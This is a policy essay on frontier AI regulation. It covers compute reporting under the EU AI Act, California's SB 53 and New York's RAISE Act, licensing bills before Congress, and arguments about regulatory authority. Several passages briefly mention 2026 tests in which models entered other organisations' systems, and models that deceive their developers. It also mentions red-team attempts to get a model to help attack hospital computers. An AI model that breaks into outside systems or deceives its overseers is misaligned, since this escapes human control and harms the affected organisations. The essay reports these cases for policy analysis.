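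The Act's separate requirement to publish summaries of training data provides some evidence of what providers do when a duty comes without fines. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found no summaries for some of the newest models, including one of two related OpenAI models. Many providers had evidently complied without facing immediate fines. But they knew the fines were coming, and publishing a summary is a different task from reporting compute, so we can't infer how many would have reported their runs.

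The European Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It does not require them to tell the state how many operations they used. Each developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days. If people face imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer whose group had revenue above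 $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. Some of the regulated firms wanted the law, or at least accepted it. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several industry groups among its opponents.

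The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The 2026 cases in which models entered other organisations' systems during tests would probably fall outside it unless they involved such deception. Companies probably did more than the law would have required by disclosing these cases.

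New York's RAISE Act is similar but will take effect only on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A developer's first violation will cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

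The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also goes beyond reporting by requiring a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

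| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Must the developer report compute? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023) and proposed rule (2024) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Runs above the line and the capacity of clusters | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the 1950 Act | Order revoked, rule never completed |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes, the estimated figure | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force, with fines available since August |
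| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No, compute triggers other duties | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No, compute triggers other duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

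### Whether the duties are justified

For Raz, an order can bind people only if it serves reasons they already have. Developers have a reason to share information about dangers their models may pose to other people, because they know more about those dangers than anyone else. They publicly acknowledged this reason in 2023, when they promised to share information about risks with governments. A duty to report dangerous incidents serves it directly, while a duty to report compute serves it indirectly by helping officials identify which models to ask about. The exact compute threshold is "nested" in this general reason, just as a tax bill is nested in the reason to support public services.

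The laws have better mandates than the American order did. Elected legislatures enacted the two state laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the AI Act. The order relied on a defence production statute to collect information about dangers to the public. A court applying the major questions doctrine might have objected, though the statute expressly allows officials to collect information, and reporting is a small burden for a large company. The order's more obvious weakness was that a new president could revoke it in a day.

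Reporting is also one of the few matters over which a new regulator can show that it has authority. An agency needs little knowledge of AI to receive a number and check it against chip purchases. The European AI Office has much wider powers: it can demand changes to a model or order a provider to withdraw it from the market. Processing notifications well would not show that the Office could judge which changes to demand. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements through rulemaking, and it would need to justify each addition.

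Unlike the reports in the certificate scheme, an incident report can be useful even if no other firm files one. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than fifty people. If reporting costs a firm $3 million, as in the certificate scheme, a report with more than a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing a $1 billion loss is worth making whatever the firm's rivals do. The managers' second premise, that nobody has enough reason to comply until others do, is therefore false for these reports.

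Reporting may also cost much less than $3 million. The Commerce Department expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Divided among fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The estimate does not include the risk of a leak.

Most of the benefit of reporting goes to the public, so a firm that considers only its profits may not report. European penalties deter this much better than California's. A firm with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to €600 million, and even a 1 per cent chance of that would outweigh most reporting costs. California's limit of $1 million would not by itself persuade a firm that expected to lose $3 million by reporting. California can fine each failure separately, and a lawsuit would damage a firm's reputation, but the state's law still relies heavily on developers believing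 that they ought to comply. That is reasonable for safety frameworks, which many developers had already accepted.

Compute reporting is less valuable when only some firms do it. Officials can learn about a single training run from one report, but they need reports from nearly every firm to know how fast the field is growing or who is ahead. The firms with the most to hide are also the most likely not to report, which is a good reason to check chip purchases as well as rely on firms' honesty.

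### Whether compute still tracks danger

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the American plan's computing thresholds. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities, and the proxy gets worse as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and a developer could build an equally capable model far below the American line. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it, which doesn't count as training.

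*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Officials should raise the threshold as the field advances if they want to identify the most advanced models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. A regulator that raises it would stop watching new models as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023.

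California's legislature acknowledged this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. In the EU, providers can contest a classification, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

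A rough proxy for danger is good enough for a duty only to report information, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold just has to do some paperwork. The objection to using a rough proxy is much stronger when a compute threshold triggers expensive evaluations and security measures, as in Europe. There, officials should use compute to decide which models to examine and base heavier duties on what they find. They also need another way to learn about dangerous models below the threshold, such as reports from employees or outside researchers.

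### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Some people object to forced disclosure even when the burden is small. Forcing a company to speak may seem worse than forbidding it to act, because the state makes the company contribute to the case against itself. American courts also treat some compelled disclosures as violations of free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

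This objection has little force against a compute figure, which is a fact reported privately to officials, like income on a tax return. It is stronger against a published account of catastrophic risk, because a company may disagree with the state about what counts as one. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting large developers write their own frameworks and by excusing reasonable statements made in good faith. But a developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. It must publish any important revision, with its reasons, within thirty days, so the public can at least see the change.

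Trade secrets are a more practical concern. A rival that learned about the 3.6 × 10²⁵-operation run could estimate that it took about 25 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $50 million. Details of the developer's security or planned training would be worth even more to a spy. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

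The laws offer some protection against disclosure. The European Commission must keep the information confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents. Developers must justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. These rules can't stop a hacker or a careless official from revealing a report. An agency that doesn't need an exact figure could ask only which of several broad ranges a training run's compute falls into, so that a leak would reveal less.

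If nobody outside the agency can read the reports, the public also cannot tell whether officials use them well, and firms have less evidence that the agency deserves to be obeyed. California addresses this by requiring an annual summary of incidents, without the developers' names, starting in January 2027. The summary would be more useful if it also explained how officials responded.

### From reports to control

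Opponents of reporting often fear that it will lead to control, because officials with a list of large training runs and a staff to study them can more easily demand changes or require permission. Members of Congress have already proposed bills that would require approval before release. In Europe, moving from reporting to control needs no new law, because the Commission receives the notifications and can also order a provider to reduce risks.

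But governments have also loosened their requirements. The United States revoked its reporting order, and New York cut the penalties in its law by 90 per cent before it took effect. Reports may also weaken the case for control by showing that large training runs are less dangerous than officials feared. Without reports, officials who want stricter rules and their critics both have to rely on speculation.

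Lawmakers can make the fear less reasonable by separating the power to require reports from the power to require permission. A reporting statute can bar the agency from delaying a training run and require a new vote of the legislature before the agency can make runs subject to permission. New York's text leaves some doubt. It gives the regulator no express power to reject a developer's statement, but it lets the regulator decide what the statement must contain, and no large developer may operate a frontier model without one. If officials kept asking for more information before accepting a filing as complete, the duty to register would start to work as a licence.

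## Licensing of frontier AI

A licensing law forbids the activity until officials permit it, whereas a reporting duty allows it by default. The developer therefore has to supply the evidence, since officials can refuse a license just because they are unconvinced.

Suppose developers finish 100 models in a year. Tests show that 60 are safe and 5 are dangerous, but are inconclusive about the other 35, of which 2 are actually dangerous. If officials must prove danger to block a model, developers can release 95 models, including those 2. If developers must prove safety, they can release only 60, and the 35 untested by any conclusive result are withheld, 33 of them harmless. Putting the burden on developers is therefore better only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 16.5 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. That ratio is plausible if the danger is an engineered pathogen,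 but implausible if it is bad tax advice.

Legislators can soften the default with a deadline. Under a 1938 American law, a company had to apply before selling a new drug, but it could start selling after sixty days if officials had not objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. She had no proof that the drug caused birth defects, but the company had not shown that it was safe. In other countries, the drug caused severe malformations in thousands of children. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. The episode is strong evidence that licensing can prevent a disaster before anyone has proved the danger, though we can't learn from it how many useful drugs the same caution delayed.

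### Licences to develop, deploy and operate

A development licence permits a developer to begin a training run. Officials cannot test the model, because it doesn't exist yet. They would have to predict its abilities from those of smaller models, and could miss an ability that appears only at larger sizes. They are better able to judge whether the developer has secure computers, whether it will test the model during training, and who has the power to stop the run. A sensible development licence would therefore certify the developer rather than each training run, much as a driving licence certifies the driver.

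A deployment licence is permission to release a finished model. Because the model already exists, officials can test it for dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards, but they also need to know what users will do with it and which tools they will connect to it. A licence that covers only release to customers does not address theft of the model before release or accidents during the developer's own tests, such as those in 2026 in which models entered outside systems.

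An operating licence is continuing permission to run a model, which officials can suspend or make subject to conditions. It requires less prediction than the others but much more monitoring, since someone has to collect and read incident reports. It also works badly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because officials cannot suspend downloaded copies without finding them.

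A legislature can combine these licences, as Congress did when it required both a construction permit and an operating licence for nuclear reactors.

### The case for licensing in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show officials what developers were doing, and some way of enforcing the standards. Licensing was one enforcement option, which they thought suitable only for the highest-risk activities.

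The proposed standards included assessing risks before release, letting outsiders examine the model, basing the release decision on the results, and watching for new dangers afterwards. A developer can follow all of these procedures and still have a dangerous model. An official deciding on a licence also needs to know how much danger is too much, and nobody had settled that in 2023.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made a broader case for licensing in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that regulators had relied too heavily on after-the-fact remedies, which often left injured people with no redress. They wanted developers of high-risk systems to justify them in advance by showing that they are secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

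Officials can apply some of these requirements now. For example, they can run a bank's lending model on past applications and count its mistakes. This kind of test is harder to run on a general model whose main danger is that it might help with an attack nobody has tried. But it is still fair to ask the developer for evidence, because the developer created the risk and holds most of the information about it.

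### Permission without a licensing law

The US government began controlling releases in 2026 without waiting for Congress. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, and said this process should not become "the long-term default".

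President Trump's executive order of that month had called participation in government vetting voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

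The officials may have been right to worry about these models, which were unusually good at finding flaws in software. But a developer cannot meet unpublished criteria, and it would struggle to appeal a decision that officials deny making. A licensing statute would at least give it published criteria to meet and a court to appeal to.

### The proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. The bills, none of which has become law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

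Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess developers and their models. Schiff had already praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

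The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

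The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations instead of models, so development would remain permitted by default. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still contains no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

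Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that officials would have to prove this risk to a court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

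| Proposal | Who must prove what | Who may block a model | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer must win approval | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Independent verification, then a decision before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer's model must meet government standards | The Secretary of Commerce | Government tests before internal use or release, plus emergency orders |
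| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Secretary must justify a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Order first, then a hearing and court review, with expiry after 45 or 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show an imminent risk of a listed kind | A court, at the government's request | Evaluators report the risk within 72 hours, then officials go to court |

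When the government can stop a model matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both make the government prove its case, but only FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop the model before the case is decided. If a court needs three weeks to decide whether a model is helping people attack power stations, that difference could outweigh everything else in the two texts.

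The scope of FRONTIER's emergency power also depends on the word "imminent". Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills fifty people. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to persuade the regulator to approve the model despite that risk. Under FRONTIER, the developer's lawyer would argue that no attack is imminent, and the Secretary's lawyer would answer that the July text covers any "present or impending" risk and that this one is present from the day of release. The judge's reading could turn that power into a broad power over releases or make it almost useless. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about federal and Californian proposals, which assume that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe.

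Under FRONTIER's July version, the verification organisations would instead assess whether a developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $3 billion and a 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, since the expected loss is $2 billion. But most of the benefits would go to the company and its customers, while the disaster might harm people who are neither. As with any rule that compares total benefits with total losses, there still needs to be a reason why those people should accept the risk.

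The July version has one clear advantage over the government's conduct in 2026. It would let federal officials restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, which would require them to put their finding in writing and defend it.

### Why permission needs more justification than reporting

Wrongly requiring a report wastes some of a firm's staff time, but wrongly refusing a licence may lose the firm everything it spent on the model, and it denies the model's benefits to people who had no say in the decision. The agency also needs to know more to license a model than it would to require a report, because it can't judge whether the model is safe to release without understanding its abilities and likely users. It could refuse too often for years without anyone being able to show it, since a mistaken refusal, like a mistaken ban, prevents the use that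 would have shown it was wrong.

Licensing also gives officials bargaining power. An official who can delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars can ask for favours unrelated to safety, such as a discount for the government or silence about a policy dispute. A developer with rivals close behind might agree. A reporting requirement gives officials less such power, because the developer can file its report and carry on.

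The best argument for accepting these dangers is that penalties after the event fail for very large harms. If a firm with $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion in damage, it can pay for only a tenth, so a purely self-interested firm would take precautions as if the damage were ten times smaller. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This should help with ordinary harms, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay. If nobody could repair or compensate for a harm, the state can act effectively only beforehand.

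### The first refusal

Suppose the legislature requires a licence to release any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and tells the agency to grant one if the model is "acceptably safe". The agency has approved every application so far. One of the five firms then applies to release a model that its own staff consider safe. The agency's testers try 200 times to get the model to help attack a hospital's computers, and succeed three times. The agency refuses the licence, although no law, industry code or earlier decision specifies how many successes are too many.

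Premise 5 of the managers' bootstrapping argument, that a regulator cannot know what to require before the activity exists, was a weak objection to the reporting order but is a serious objection to licensing. Three successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 1.5 per cent, but with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. No one knows, either, how much the model's help would add to what an attacker could learn elsewhere.

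Even if all 200 attempts had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1.5 per cent, by a standard approximation that divides 3 by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce 15,000 successes. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The developer cannot prove that its model is safe, and the agency cannot prove that it is dangerous, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The legislature wrote "acceptably safe" without defining it, and so in effect decided every borderline case against the developer, perhaps without noticing. It could have told the developer what to achieve by requiring a particular test and a maximum rate of success. That maximum would be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are.

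Premise 1, that a duty needs a supporting practice, fails for the same reason as before, because the duty not to release a model without a licence comes from a valid statute. But a different practice is missing, an agreed way of testing AI models. When a mechanic fails a car's brakes, other mechanics would use the same test and get much the same result. The agency has no such test, so it invents its standard while applying it. Refusing this firm a licence comes close to imposing a retroactive rule, since the firm built the model before anyone could have told it what the standard was.

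Premise 2 holds that nobody has enough reason to comply until others do. But a firm has a reason to hold back a dangerous model even if its rivals release theirs, because its own model would still be dangerous. Rivals' releases can reduce the amount of harm this prevents. If the model would cause an expected $40 million of harm a month, and a foreign developer will release one in six months that makes it redundant to attackers, holding it back prevents at most $240 million of harm. Domestic rivals need licences too, which helps the agency's case, because a firm that would be cautious if its competitors were can rely on a licensing law more than on their promises.

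On Raz's reading, premise 3 is about whether the firm would conform better to its own reasons by following the agency. Suppose each judges 100 borderline models, of which 10 are dangerous. The firm would release 5 dangerous models and withhold 5 harmless ones, making 10 mistakes. The agency would release 2 dangerous models and withhold 30 harmless ones, making 32. But if a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the firm's mistakes add up to 105 and the agency's to 70. The agency does better whenever a dangerous release is more than about eight times as bad, so it can have authority even if it is wrong more often than the firm.

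The firm must also be able to know this, but there are no earlier refusals to show how good the agency's judgment is. The agency can partly make up for that by showing the firm its test results and letting outside experts repeat the tests. The firm should also admit that its own judgment is suspect, since it profits from finding the model safe.

The agency has a good answer to premise 4, that force without authority is mere force, because the legislature clearly gave it the power to refuse. Hughes would still ask whether an outright refusal was necessary. The agency could have allowed the firm to offer the model only to hospitals' own security staff, much as the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5. An outright refusal is hard to justify if that restriction would remove most of the danger. Otherwise, the agency has a reasonable case for a short refusal, provided it tells the firm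 which results would change its decision and promises to repeat the tests by a fixed date.

### Small firms, open models and friendly regulators

Opponents of licensing often say that it protects large companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million, it takes 0.2 per cent of a developer's budget of $10 billion, but 20 per cent of a budget of $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that licences to build or distribute powerful AI could also leave society dependent on a few developers, so that a flaw in one widely used model would affect almost everyone.

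Legislators can reduce the problem by making duties depend on size. In the July version of FRONTIER, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire a verification organisation for continuing assessment. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and had no revenue would not count as large, although its models might be the most dangerous in the country. Spending or computing power alone would be a better test.

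A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt almost all university research, at least for now. Open release is harder to judge. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers find its flaws and small companies build on it without asking permission, but an official who approves it is making an irreversible decision based on a few weeks of evidence. It seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for open release than for a service that the developer can switch off. The argument for this stricter standard weakens if people can already download an equally capable foreign model, because refusal would then burden domestic researchers and protect almost nobody.

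Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they oversee. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This forbids paying for a favourable report, but developers may still stop hiring an evaluator that often reports dangers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they report that auditors became much more honest when officials assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The factories then polluted less. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way, though with only a handful of qualified organisations, it would have few to choose from.

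The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require government auditors to report each year on whether the verification organisations remained independent of the industry. It contains less about the regulator itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who must write the rules for developers and evaluators. An office with few experts will depend on the companies for explanations and is likely to adopt their view of what is safe.

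Under the SAFE draft, evaluators work for the government, so developers don't pay them. But evaluators who spend their days inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. They also answer to politicians, who could favour one developer over another. Rotating evaluators regularly would help limit the companies' influence, and publishing the reasons for each decision would help limit both the companies' influence and the politicians'.

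### Building the standard before the licence

A legislature can postpone the hardest decisions by requiring reports and tests before it requires permission. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something like this in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above a compute threshold. The U.S. Senate text would then require a plan for permanent oversight that used the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements.

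During the testing period, officials could also practise by recording whether they would have licensed each new model, while the developer remained free to release it. Suppose they would have refused 12 of 40 models, and over the next year 2 of those 12 and 1 of the other 28 cause serious incidents. Refusals would have prevented two of the three incidents and held back ten models that caused none. A working licensing system cannot produce this comparison, because the models it refuses are never released. The results would also give developers the record they need to judge whether the agency deserves to be followed.

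Nobody should run this experiment with a model that might help to start a pandemic, so officials would need an emergency power from the beginning. The SAFE draft takes roughly this approach, letting the Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once while most other measures wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Standards based on one year's models may fit the next year's badly, and developers would have 18 more months to gain the political strength that Wansley warns about.

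Standards built from companies' reports may also describe only what the companies already do. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding standards. A regulator that averaged five companies' safety frameworks would meet that demand only formally. It needs its own testers, and evidence from people with no stake in a release, to notice a danger that every developer has overlooked.

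Licensing could begin before the agency finishes all its standards. Testers may agree on how to measure a model's help with a known kind of cyberattack long before they agree on how to detect a model that deceives its developer. The legislature could therefore start with the dangers that have a published test, and vote again before adding others. Until then, the agency could order a developer to test for deception and report the results, but it could refuse a licence only for failing a test published in advance.
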